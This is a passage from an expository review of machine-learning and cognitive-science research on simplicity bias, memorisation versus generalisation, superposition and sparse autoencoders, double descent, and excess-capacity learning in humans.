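The explanation depends on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when more complex ones would fit the data as well or better. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises recent evidence that common network designs and training methods make simple, compressible functions much more likely than choosing a function at random would. Other studies have found that networks fit simple patterns early in training and complex ones later.

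Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether such a bias can predict what a network learns. Their networks had to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one experiment, the digit's colour was also a guide to the answer, but an unreliable one. In their theory, a network uses the feature with the lowest total of

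$$L(\text{model}) + N \times (\text{extra bits per example}),$$

where the extra bits measure how much worse the model predicts than the best possible one. Suppose that using colour takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while using shape takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. Colour gives the shorter total up to 5,000 examples, and shape does after that.

Networks trained on different amounts of data did switch from colour to shape. In a second experiment, the images carried arbitrary watermark patterns that also helped to predict the answer. The networks used shape at first and switched to the watermarks once they had enough examples to make memorising the watermarks worthwhile. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Simplicity bias can therefore hurt a network's performance in new surroundings by making it rely on colour,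 or help by keeping it from relying on watermarks.

Marty and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by how easily networks learned it. They trained networks on one feature at a time and added up the excess loss until the network had learned it. Measuring complexity this way comes close to assuming that networks learn easy things first, but the prediction could still have failed, because they used measurements of separate features to predict what happens when the features compete.

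To measure complexity without training anything, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a short Python program, compressed the code and any data it needs with four standard compressors, and took the smallest compressed size. For 4,096 urns with eight types of ball, $M$'s data include a table of 32,768 probabilities, which $G$ does not need.

This measure is usefully independent of the networks' behaviour, but it doesn't capture which operations are easy for a transformer. In three classification conditions, the compressed programs for $M$ and $G$ were about equally long when there were few items, yet the networks clearly memorised. Memorising a few items must have been easier for them than copying a label from the sequence. Wurgaft and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying the code size of $G$ by five in those conditions. They openly acknowledge this, but it means they adjusted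 the measure to fit the behaviour.

### The circuits behind the strategies

The equation predicts a network's behaviour without using its weights, so a good fit doesn't show that the network contains two separate strategies. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for separate strategies inside two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences where the next state depends only on the current one. In a Markov chain of daily weather, rain might follow a rainy day 70% of the time, even though it rains on only 30% of days.

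A network can generalise or memorise using either single states (how often it rains) or pairs of states (what follows rain), which makes four strategies. Gibson and colleagues found a circuit for each. The circuit that generalises from pairs is an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and outputs what came next. The memorising circuit for pairs averages information about all the neighbouring pairs into a "task vector" that identifies the chain, and later layers use this vector to retrieve the chain's probabilities.

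When the researchers replaced the task vector from one chain with one from another, the network's predictions followed the second chain. This is good evidence that the network uses the vector in this way. The vector also seems to be compressed in the sense discussed earlier. Using simple decoders, the researchers found that it represents which chains are likely rather than the frequencies of the pairs.

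These networks learn distinct strategies, and the order in which they appear partly fits the loss-complexity account. With a moderate number of chains, the networks first learned to generalise from pairs and later memorised. But two thresholds separated the outcomes, and the account does not fully explain either threshold.

With fewer than about 94 chains, networks memorised without ever generalising from pairs. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to competition between two circuits. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more influence over the output, and therefore more of the training signal, even if the other would eventually predict better. To test this, they slowed the learning of one part of the induction head and changed nothing else. The threshold roughly doubled, although the losses and program lengths of the ideal strategies did not change.

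They also sped up memorising by giving the network each chain's identity, which raised the threshold tenfold. This result is weaker evidence against the loss-complexity account, because that information makes memorising simpler as well as faster.

With 94 chains, 64 networks that differed only in their random starting weights split into a group that generalised early and a group that still hadn't after 50,000 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues' equation doesn't account for this split, because it gives every network the same mixture in the same conditions.

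The second threshold was estimated by extrapolation at about 7,000 chains, though a second method put it nearer 5,000. As the number of chains $K$ approached 7,000, the time before memorising took over grew roughly as $1/(7000-K)^2$, so it was about four times as long for 5,250 chains as for 3,500. Above the threshold, Gibson and colleagues expect networks to generalise indefinitely, because their later layers can't retrieve so many chains reliably. If they are right, memorising is no longer among the programs the network can run, which is the kind of constraint that bounded optimality considers. The loss-complexity equation also predicts a steep rise, but $N^{*}$ stays finite as long as $M$ has the lower loss.

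The strategies may not be independent either. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh et al., 2025) found that two competing strategies shared parts of their circuits. In its experiments, in-context learning couldn't emerge quickly unless the strategy that later displaced it was also slowly developing. An equation that only weighs the strategies against each other leaves out how one can help the other develop.

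### Generalising as unfinished memorising

Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that in regression the generalising strategy, $G$, is roughly a simplified version of the memorising strategy, $M$. Suppose every training task has a slope of 1 or −1, and a network estimates the slope from noisy examples in its context. $G$ reports something close to the estimate. $M$ reports nearly 1 when the estimate is clearly positive and nearly −1 when it is clearly negative, so its answer is an S-shaped function of the estimate. $G$ uses a straight line, which is the simplest approximation to that curve. A network learning the curve would therefore pass through generalisation first.

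They derived this for kernel machines, which learn only how to weight a fixed set of features and can't develop circuits. The kernel machines generalised and were predicted to memorise later. In simulations, a related type of network with fixed features did both. One such network, trained on just four carefully spaced tasks, generalised almost perfectly and showed no sign of memorising after a billion examples.

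Turnbull and Simon's experiment on transformers is a more direct problem for Wurgaft and colleagues' measure of complexity. They always used 256 tasks with the same average and spread, but changed the kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur. Networks trained on ordinary random tasks memorised earliest. Networks trained on tasks with 30% of the usual kurtosis memorised later, and networks trained on tasks with zero kurtosis kept generalising throughout training.

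The loss of the ideal memoriser hardly changed, and a table of 256 tasks is about the same length in each case. If anything, the adjusted sets were easier to describe because they were symmetric. So a measure based on compressed programs gives little reason to expect the difference in timing. Turnbull and Simon tested only linear regression, and it isn't clear that generalising is a simplified form of memorising in other settings.

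Their results and the race between circuits both suggest that complexity should mean difficulty of learning, as it does for Marty and colleagues, rather than program length. The trade-off between loss and complexity might then still hold, but predicting it would require details of the network and its training that rational analysis is meant to do without.

The equation would also be hard to apply to a large language model. Wurgaft and colleagues could write down both ideal predictors because they had designed the tasks themselves, and their transformers represented each input with only 64 numbers. Nobody can list the tasks in a large sample of web text or specify the distribution they come from, and many more than two strategies may compete there. Even for the small networks, the fitted equation covers only sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues have not yet extended it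 to new tasks, where it matters most whether a network has memorised.

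## Superposition: more features than dimensions in a neural network

Program length and width both limit what a network can learn. A layer's width is the number of values, or dimensions, it uses to represent each input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that a small network can store more features, meaning properties of the input, than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely present. This is called superposition.

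### The toy model

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ made-up features. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the $n$ values into $m$ dimensions and then tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. The bias $b$ is a constant added to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

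$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

In the smallest case, a network has two features and one dimension. It can store one feature and drop the other, or it can store the difference, $h = x_1 - x_2$. When only one feature is present, the sign of $h$ shows which one it is, and the network rebuilds it perfectly. When both are present they partly cancel out, and each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. If the features are equally important and each is present in a fraction $p$ of inputs, the expected losses are

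$$L_{\text{drop}} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \qquad L_{\text{share}} = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

| How often each feature is present | Loss from dropping one | Loss from sharing the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is better when each feature is present less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%.

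*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains why rarity matters so much by separating two kinds of interference between features. If each feature is present with probability $p$, the chance that one is present without the other grows in proportion to $p$, while the chance that both are present grows with $p^2$. Here the ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is present, so errors occur only in the much rarer case when both are. Without a ReLU, a feature present alone would produce an incorrect negative value for the other. Accordingly, Elhage and colleagues' linear networks never stored more features than they had dimensions, however rare the features were.

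### Five features in two dimensions

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the best arrangement changed as the features became rarer.

| How often each feature is present | Inputs with two or more features | What the network stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 20% | 26% | The four most important, in two opposite pairs |
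| 10% | 8% | All five, as a pentagon |

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so if each has length 1, their overlap is $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$. Each direction's overlap with the other two is $\cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the five outputs before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative values to 0. A bias of −0.31 would remove the two small positive values, but it would also lower the correct output from 1 to 0.69.

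The network can compensate by making the directions longer, but this distorts weaker values. With directions 1.2 times as long and a bias of −0.45, a value of 1 comes out as 1, but a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28. The trained networks used a slight negative bias, which reduces interference and distorts weak values less.

Some mistakes can't be corrected. If features 1 and 3 are both present with a value of 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The hidden layer then holds the same two numbers as when feature 2 is present alone at 0.62, so no later layer could distinguish the two inputs. But when each feature is present in 5% of inputs, only about 2% of inputs contain two or more features.

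Elhage and colleagues also varied the frequency of a single feature. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the other four, the best network did not represent it and arranged the others in two opposite pairs. Training often got stuck in a worse arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. The results are therefore better evidence about which arrangement is best than about what a single training run will produce.

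When features occur together, networks compress them differently. The networks put such features at right angles if there were enough dimensions, and side by side if there weren't. With even fewer dimensions, a network merged a pair into one direction that represented their sum. This merging is a form of abstraction, because the network no longer distinguishes the two features. It suits features that usually occur together, while superposition suits features that rarely do.

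### Environment, resource and utility

The experiment's three quantities match terms in the two accounts of rationality. How often features occur describes the environment, width is a limited resource, and importance is utility. In the five-feature example, width and importance stay fixed while the environment changes, and the best representation changes with it.

This match is an interpretation. The closest thing to it in the literature is *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which asks how networks allocate limited capacity to features. It measures each feature's share of the dimensions by

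$$C_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature with its own dimension has a capacity of 1, and each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 2/5. In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each feature that shares dimensions. In that model, sharing can be optimal only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. A feature that is 1 or −1 in a fraction $p$ of inputs, and 0 otherwise, has a kurtosis of $1/p$, so it must be present in less than a third of inputs for sharing to be optimal.

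The environment, width and importance don't fully determine what a network stores. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that narrow networks represented some features and dropped others even when all the features were equally frequent and important. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, changed the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training. With the same data and width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss, so a poor setting can leave a network far from optimal.

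Superposition saves dimensions, whereas the sparse coding described earlier for the visual cortex saves activity and may use more dimensions. Superposition doesn't let a layer store more bits, because the number of distinguishable states still depends on the layer's width and precision.

Saving dimensions can also make computation harder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof about features that are either present or absent. If only a few are present at a time, the width needed to store them grows with the logarithm of their number, so doubling the number adds only a fixed amount of width. But suppose a network must compute new features, each recording whether two existing ones are both present. A network that can compute any chosen list of these new features needs a width that grows at least as fast as the square root of the list's length,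 so doubling the list raises the minimum width by about 40%.

Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition. These models run only part of the network on each input, so extra neurons that stay inactive add little computation. If computation is the scarce resource, there is then less need for features to share neurons. Checking this prediction would test the resource reading more directly, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction.

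Like any code fitted to an environment, superposition can also fail on inputs that are rare in that environment. An attacker can alter an input so that it activates many overlapping directions at once, which rarely happened in training. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Training a network to resist attacks doesn't always reduce superposition, however. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that this training reduced the number of features when the task was demanding relative to the network's capacity, but could increase it when the task was simple.

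### What sparse autoencoders recover and miss

Nobody knows the features of a large language model in advance, so researchers estimate them, often with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activation vector $h$ into a longer list $z$ of mostly zero values, and then rebuilds the vector:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few values in $z$ active, often with a penalty. The values in $z$ are called latents, and each column of $D$ is a candidate feature direction. Researchers look at which texts activate a latent, then change its value to see how that affects the model's output.

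The best-known example is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024. Its largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. Changing selected latents altered the model's output in ways that matched their apparent meanings. *Representational Capacity* (2026) counts the study as direct evidence of superposition because it recovered far more features than the model has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), however, says that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

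The more cautious view seems right, because researchers choose the number of latents. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with two true features. A randomly constructed set of 1,000 latents scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best set of two. So we can't infer the number of features in a model from the number of latents that an autoencoder uses.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of those three, BatchTopK, recovered only three features. When frequencies varied, the best design recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among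 the most common. Missing the rare features is a serious gap because they are the best suited to superposition.

The sparsity requirement can also distort the features that an autoencoder finds. Suppose a language model has one direction for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". An autoencoder that matched these features would activate two latents for "short". It can lower the sparsity penalty, with equally good reconstruction, by making the "short" latent represent both directions and leaving the "begins with S" latent inactive. Shi and colleagues review a study that found this pattern, known as absorption, in Google's Gemma 2 model. Absorption can happen even if the model's two directions are at right angles, with no superposition. Some of the economy in an autoencoder's description may therefore come from its training objective and not from the language model.

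These failures concern the method of finding features, so they don't refute superposition. But they leave the evidence for superposition much weaker in language models than in toy models, where researchers know the features and can count them.

### Superposition and the gains from scale

A language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls fairly regularly as the model gets larger. Liu and colleagues propose that superposition explains part of this. In their version of the toy model, some features are much more common than others. If a network stores only the most common features, its loss comes from the ones it drops, and the benefit of extra width depends on how common those are. For example, when the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$, doubling the width should reduce the loss by only about 13%.

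If a network stores all the features with some overlap, the loss comes mainly from interference. In a network of width $m$, a direction of length 1 has $m$ components whose squares add up to 1, so each squared component averages $1/m$. The typical squared overlap between two directions is therefore about $1/m$. Doubling the width halves this overlap, and in the toy model, doubling the width roughly halved the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies.

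Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on size. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Doubling the width thus removes about 47% of the part that depends on size.

The agreement is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature and measured overlaps only in the output layer, which has a direction for every token. A model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions can't put all those directions at right angles, so some overlap is unavoidable. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Wider models usually have more layers, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so depth may account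 for some of the improvement. A more direct test would change the amount of interference in language models of the same width and depth, then check whether the loss changes as predicted.

### Features that aren't separate directions

The claim that features outnumber dimensions assumes that we can count features, which some representations in language models make difficult. Shi and colleagues review evidence that several models represent the days of the week as points around a circle in two dimensions. Moving a model's representation to a different day's position in this plane changed its answers to simple calendar questions. But the circle could also result from compressing correlated features that each have their own direction, so it doesn't show what the underlying features are.

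An autoencoder captures a curved representation badly because each latent stands for a single direction. In one study of Llama 3.1, autoencoders covered curved representations with many latents, each active on a small part of the curve. In the representation of years, some latents responded to particular decades and others to the final digit. Counting these latents as separate features would exaggerate the amount of superposition.

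*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different objection, which applies even if features are directions. In the toy model, overlap between independent features saves space but introduces error. The paper argues that overlap between related features carries information about how they are related, and supports this with a fairly small set of features that people had rated for meaning. If "warm" and "hot" point in similar directions, whatever the model learns about one can partly carry over to the other. A wider model might then keep this overlap even if it had room to remove it, whereas overlap that exists only to save space should shrink as width increases.

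## Learning with more capacity than the data require

The toy networks overlapped their features because they had too few dimensions to keep them apart. Many practical networks, by contrast, have more than enough adjustable weights to memorise every training example, and many of these still predict new cases well. This conflicts with the classical view, which *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* summarises, that a model that can memorise arbitrary data shouldn't be expected to generalise. Dubova and Sloman (2026), in *Excess Capacity Learning*, propose that people may sometimes learn this way too. If they are right, a learner doesn't have to discard details to generalise, which removes one of the main reasons for expecting compressed representations.

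### Constrained, sufficient and excess capacity

Dubova and Sloman define capacity as the resources a learner devotes to encoding its past experiences, relative to what it would need to capture all their details. Constrained capacity is less than the learner would need, sufficient capacity is just enough, and excess capacity is more than enough.

Capacity is relative to experience, so it can change while the learner stays the same. Suppose a learner classifies points on a page by drawing one straight line between two classes. If three points aren't in a row, a line can produce any labelling of them. This isn't true of four points. If they form a diamond, no line can separate the top and bottom points from the left and right ones. The learner can therefore memorise arbitrary labels for three points, but its capacity is too limited to do so for thirty.

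A conference paper with the same title by Dubova and Sloman (2023) sets out what each level of capacity implies.

| Capacity | Memory for past cases | Predictions for new cases | Effect of learning from a different sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Loses details | Good if the learner keeps the right pattern | Small |
| Sufficient | Exact | Often poor | Large |
| Excess | Exact | Can be good | Can be small |

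The "can be" matters, since they stress that learners with excess capacity sometimes make wildly unreliable predictions.

The Santa Fe Institute's *Upending assumptions about learning, inspired by an AI phenomenon* (2026) gives the example of someone who has a bad burger. With constrained capacity, she remembers only that she generally likes burgers. With excess capacity, she also remembers the restaurant and the day of the week, and the day is useful because it indicates which chef is working. The example is a little too easy, because under any account of rational learning she should remember a detail that predicts the quality of the food. The more surprising claim is that storing details that predict nothing can be harmless, or even help.

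### Random labels and double descent

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels in a standard collection of photographs, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained image-recognition networks on the result. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorising individual pictures. Networks of the same design also learned the correct labels perfectly, and those networks recognised new pictures well. So a lack of capacity to memorise can't explain why they generalised.

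Random labels also provide a measure of capacity. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of randomly labelled examples it can fit with almost no error. A learner has excess capacity if it trains on fewer examples than this, and constrained capacity if it trains on more.

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern they called double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. The error peaks at about the size where the model can just fit all its training data, then falls again as the model grows further. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks.

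Dubova and Sloman (2023) illustrate this with twenty noisy points from a cubic curve. A straight line misses the bends. A polynomial of degree 20 passes through every point but swings erratically between them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 also passes through every point, but stays fairly close to the true curve between them. They concede that a cubic would do best, but a learner rarely knows in advance that the true curve is a cubic.

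### Why an exact fit can predict well

A model with more weights than examples can usually fit the examples exactly in infinitely many ways, so its predictions depend on which fit the training method finds. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. In a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero, this method finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

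Suppose someone rates four burgers 4, 4, 4 and −2, where 0 is a neutral meal. She predicts each rating by adding a weight for "burger" to a weight for the date. Each date occurs only once, so she has five weights for four meals, and many different settings of the weights fit her ratings perfectly.

| Burger weight | Date weights | Sum of squared weights | Prediction for a burger on a new date |
|---|---|---|---|
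| 0 | 4, 4, 4, −2 | 52 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, −6 | 52 | 4 |
| 10 | −6, −6, −6, −12 | 352 | 10 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, −4 | 32 | 2 |

The last row has the smallest weights of any exact fit, and its prediction is close to the average rating of 2.5. The burger weight contributes to all four meals, so using it to fit what their ratings have in common keeps the weights small overall. The date weights account for the remaining differences.

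Suppose that she can store weights for only some of the dates. When she can't fit every rating, she minimises the squared error. The last column of the next table gives the expected squared error in her estimate of the average rating, assuming that ratings have a true average of 2.5 and a variance of 9.

| Number of weights | Dates stored | Prediction for a burger on a new date | Expected squared error |
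|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | The first | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | The first two | 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | The first three | −2 | 9 |
| 5 | All four | 2 | 1.69 |

Her prediction error rises and then falls again, as in double descent. With four weights, the fourth meal has no date weight, so the burger weight alone has to account for it, and that one bad meal determines every future prediction. The fifth weight lets her remember the bad meal without generalising from it so strongly.

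More experience can make her predictions worse. If she had the same four weights but only the first three meals to learn from, she would predict 3, with an expected error of about 2.1. The fourth meal raises the expected error to 9. Nakkiran and colleagues found cases in which more training data made deep networks perform worse, too.

More capacity isn't always better, either. If each meal had 36 unique details instead of one, the smallest exact fit would use the details to account for nearly everything. The burger weight would fall to 0.25 and the expected error would rise to about 5.1. An exact fit predicts well only if the details can absorb the noise but not most of the pattern.

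### Counting parameters or measuring complexity

It isn't obvious from the example that memorising the dates was what helped. If the burger weight is $w$ and the ratings are $y_i$, each date weight has to equal the remainder $y_i - w$. The sum of squared weights is then

$$w^2 + \sum_i (y_i - w)^2,$$

which is the quantity that ridge regression minimises when it has one weight and a penalty of 1. Someone who stored no dates and used this penalty would also predict 2 for a new burger. A penalty of 1 also largely rescues the learner with four weights, reducing her expected error from 9 to about 1.8. The improvement in prediction comes from shrinking the weights. The stored dates add exact memory of the old meals, and are one way to get the shrinkage.

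Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar made a more general objection in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, a paper of 2023. They argued that double descent appears because researchers plot error against the number of parameters, which is a poor measure of complexity. Many models predict a new case by taking a weighted sum of the outcomes they have seen. A model that relies heavily on a few outcomes is sensitive to noise in them, while one that spreads its reliance is not. If $s_i$ is the weight on the $i$-th of $n$ outcomes, the effective number of parameters for a new case is

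$$n \sum_i s_i^2.$$

With one weight, the burger eater gives each of her four ratings a weight of 1/4, so the effective number is 4 × 4 × (1/4)² = 1. With four weights, she gives the last rating a weight of 1 and the others none, so the effective number is 4. With five weights, she gives each rating a weight of 1/5, so the effective number is 0.64. On this measure, the learner with the most weights is the simplest. If we order the five learners by effective complexity, their expected error rises steadily from 1.69 to 9, with no second descent.

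Curth and colleagues showed that the same thing happens in the published examples of double descent that use regression and decision trees, but they didn't analyze deep networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* makes a similar point about deep networks. It notes that in statistical learning theory, the important quantity is the complexity of the hypotheses a model can express, which the number of parameters doesn't determine. But deep networks can express very complex functions, so their success needs a further explanation, such as simplicity bias.

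The objection is convincing about predictions for new cases. For each of the four old meals, however, the five-weight learner's answer depends entirely on that meal's rating, and her effective number of parameters is 4. Someone who looked only at her predictions for new burgers would conclude that she had compressed her experience into one number, but her answers about the old burgers would show that she had kept every rating.

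Memorising can also help with new cases directly. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* reviews proofs that some tasks can't be done accurately without memorisation, and evidence that natural language resembles them because many of its cases are rare. For example, readers can't work out what an unusual idiom means from a general rule, so it helps to remember it after meeting it once. Some language models explicitly store their training contexts and look up the nearest ones to predict the next word, and these models perform well. Resource rationality can account for this because the stored details affect the outcome.

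### The evidence from people

The behavioural case for excess capacity is that people have a combination of abilities that is hard to explain with theories of limited capacity. People respond faster and more accurately to items they have seen before, which suggests that they store individual cases. They also seem to form summaries. In experiments from the late 1960s that Dubova and Sloman cite, people who had learned a category classified its average member, which they had never seen, more accurately than other new members.

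Psychologists have often explained how people learn both particular episodes and general rules by assuming a separate system for each. *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024) uses simulations to argue that one system can do both. Earlier models that had to trade one ability against the other could memorise only a few of their observations. Models with excess capacity learned new episodes and rules while remembering old ones.

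This evidence counts against a learner that keeps only a summary, but it doesn't show that people have more capacity than they need. A learner that stores every example and judges new items by their similarity to those examples would also do well on the average member, because that member resembles many of them.

The conference paper also cites evidence that people's explanations are more complicated than they need to be. When people look for a rule that separates two artificial categories, they often miss the simplest one and produce a redundant rule. In realistic situations, adults have preferred explanations with several causes even when one was enough. But other studies found a preference for simple explanations, and a redundant explanation isn't evidence of redundant storage, because someone could remember very little about a case and still explain it at length.

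Dubova and Sloman acknowledge that people routinely forget, that sense organs compress their input, and that people use coarse representations to plan. They don't claim that excess capacity describes all of cognition, and they suggest that compression and expansion may occur at different stages, as seems to happen in the optic nerve and the visual cortex.

Studies of networks trained as models of vision give mixed evidence on whether learning requires excess capacity. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, the smallest transformers largely failed to learn shape perception from the visual experience of human adults or newborn chicks, while larger ones succeeded. A network can therefore be too small for the task, but the larger ones did not necessarily have more capacity than their data required. *Adding biological constraints to deep neural networks reduces their capacity to learn*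 notes that networks can learn images of pure random noise, which it describes as unlike human vision. Adding an information bottleneck, internal noise and a different response function reduced this ability without much harm to performance on natural images. Good performance on natural images therefore doesn't require the capacity to memorise noise.

### Which existing models fall where

Dubova and Sloman also sort existing models of cognition by their capacity. These are the main ones.

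| Model | Capacity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype models of categories | Constrained | They keep an average in place of the individual members |
| Word2Vec and similar models of word meaning | Constrained | They use far fewer dimensions than there are contexts |
| Rate-distortion models and autoencoders with a narrow layer | Constrained | The input can't pass through the bottleneck intact |
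| Take-the-best and other heuristics | Constrained | They rely on a simplified description of the situation |
| Large language models | Constrained | They reproduce only a small part of their training text |
| Exemplar models of categories | Sufficient | They store each example, so their resources grow with experience |
| Convolutional networks for vision | Excess | They can fit random labels and still generalise from real ones |

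The only model in the excess class is one engineers developed to recognise images. Exemplar models, which have been very successful at explaining how people learn categories, are in the sufficient class. So the proposal starts with less support from established models of human learning than its breadth might suggest.

Take-the-best fits the constrained class poorly because it limits what a person looks up more than what she stores. Dubova and Sloman recognise part of this difficulty when they say that heuristics assume a given set of cues and don't describe how people learn those cues.

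They classify language models as constrained because of estimates of how much training text the models have memorised. To make these estimates, researchers give a model the start of passages sampled from a collection known to have been used in its training, such as the 825-gigabyte Pile, and check whether it continues them word for word. Estimates for models of various sizes range from 0.2% to 1.5% of the training data. Further training on a narrower task (fine-tuning) can raise the figure, sometimes to 16%.

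These percentages are lower bounds, because a model may have stored passages that this prompt doesn't elicit, and developers often train models not to repeat text verbatim. The jump after fine-tuning shows how much stored text the method can miss.

Arithmetic supports the classification better. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. Suppose it is trained on 15 trillion tokens of about four characters each. Even if a very good compressor reduced the text to one bit per character, the text would take up 7,500 gigabytes, more than fifty times the size of the model, so the model can't have stored all of it.

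Double descent shows that learning with excess capacity can work, but some of the most capable artificial learners have far less capacity than they would need to memorise their data, which weakens the argument from artificial intelligence. Whether people are more like these learners or like those with excess capacity depends on how much detail a lifetime of experience contains compared with how much a brain can store, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

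### One representation or several

In *When do rich and noisy experiences yield one memory representation or two?*, a commentary on *Excess Capacity Learning*, Shtulman (2026) accepts that people may keep a great deal of detail but questions whether they combine it. Most of us see the sun rise and set, which suggests that it goes round the earth, and learn at school that the earth goes round the sun. If people combined both in one rich representation, the everyday observations could help make the scientific idea more robust.

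The evidence suggests that everyday and scientific views compete. In experiments, people asked to judge statements as quickly as possible are slower and less accurate on "the earth orbits the sun" than on "the moon orbits the earth". The second statement is true on both views, but the first is false on the everyday view. Shtulman lists similar conflicts in reasoning about heat, illness, probability and social groups.

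These findings support Dubova and Sloman's account of storage, because learning the scientific theory evidently doesn't erase the intuitive one. They give less support to the account of generalisation, because if people keep the details of everyday experience in a separate representation, those details can't help the scientific theory to generalise and may interfere with it. Shtulman offers this as a further consideration for the framework and doesn't claim to refute it. In another commentary, *Planning Demands Organize Representations in Excess Capacity Learning*, Harmon attributes the organisation of such representations to the demands of planning.

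### What remains of the compression claim

Bhui and colleagues argued that a learner has to compress its data to generalise beyond them. This is false as a claim about what the learner stores, because the five-weight learner and the image-recognition networks fit every training example exactly and still generalise. It is more plausible as a claim about predictions, which mustn't depend too much on the accidental details of any particular case. A learner can meet that requirement by forgetting those details, or by remembering them and giving them little influence over new cases.

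The claim that a shortage of resources leads to compression holds where researchers have measured the shortage, as with the limited range of a fly's neuron. It is weaker for long-term memory, where theorists have often assumed a shortage without measuring it. The resource-rational objective favours compression only where resources are short, so excess capacity conflicts more with that assumption about human memory than with resource rationality itself.

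### Separating the three regimes in people

An experiment could first measure capacity independently. Participants would learn arbitrary pairings of items and outcomes, with a fixed time per item, and their capacity would be the largest set they can learn perfectly. Zhu, Gibson and Rogers (2009) similarly used people's ability to learn random labels to estimate the complexity of human learning.

Suppose the limit is about 16 items. New participants would learn 8, 16 or 64 similar items whose outcomes mostly follow a rule, with some random exceptions. They would then try to recall the exceptions and predict the outcomes of new items. If capacity is constrained, people should forget many of the exceptions even in the smallest set, and their predictions should improve steadily with more examples. If people have excess capacity for small sets, those who learned 8 items should remember the exceptions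 and still predict new items fairly well. Those who learned 16 might predict worse despite having twice as many examples, and those who learned 64 should forget exceptions but predict well again.

A drop in performance at 16 would be hard to explain otherwise. The absence of a drop would be less informative, because even a mild preference for small weights nearly removes the peak, as it did for the four-weight burger eater. The experimenter should therefore also give two groups the same items with different exceptions. Among people who remember all their exceptions, the two groups should disagree a lot about new items if their capacity is only just sufficient, and mostly agree if they have excess capacity of the benign kind.

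Answering Shtulman's question requires one more comparison, using new items that share an irrelevant detail with a remembered exception. Someone with a single rich representation should shift their predictions towards the exception, because it has some influence through that detail, as the bad burger does through its date. Someone who keeps a rule and a separate list of exceptions should apply the rule and show little or no shift.

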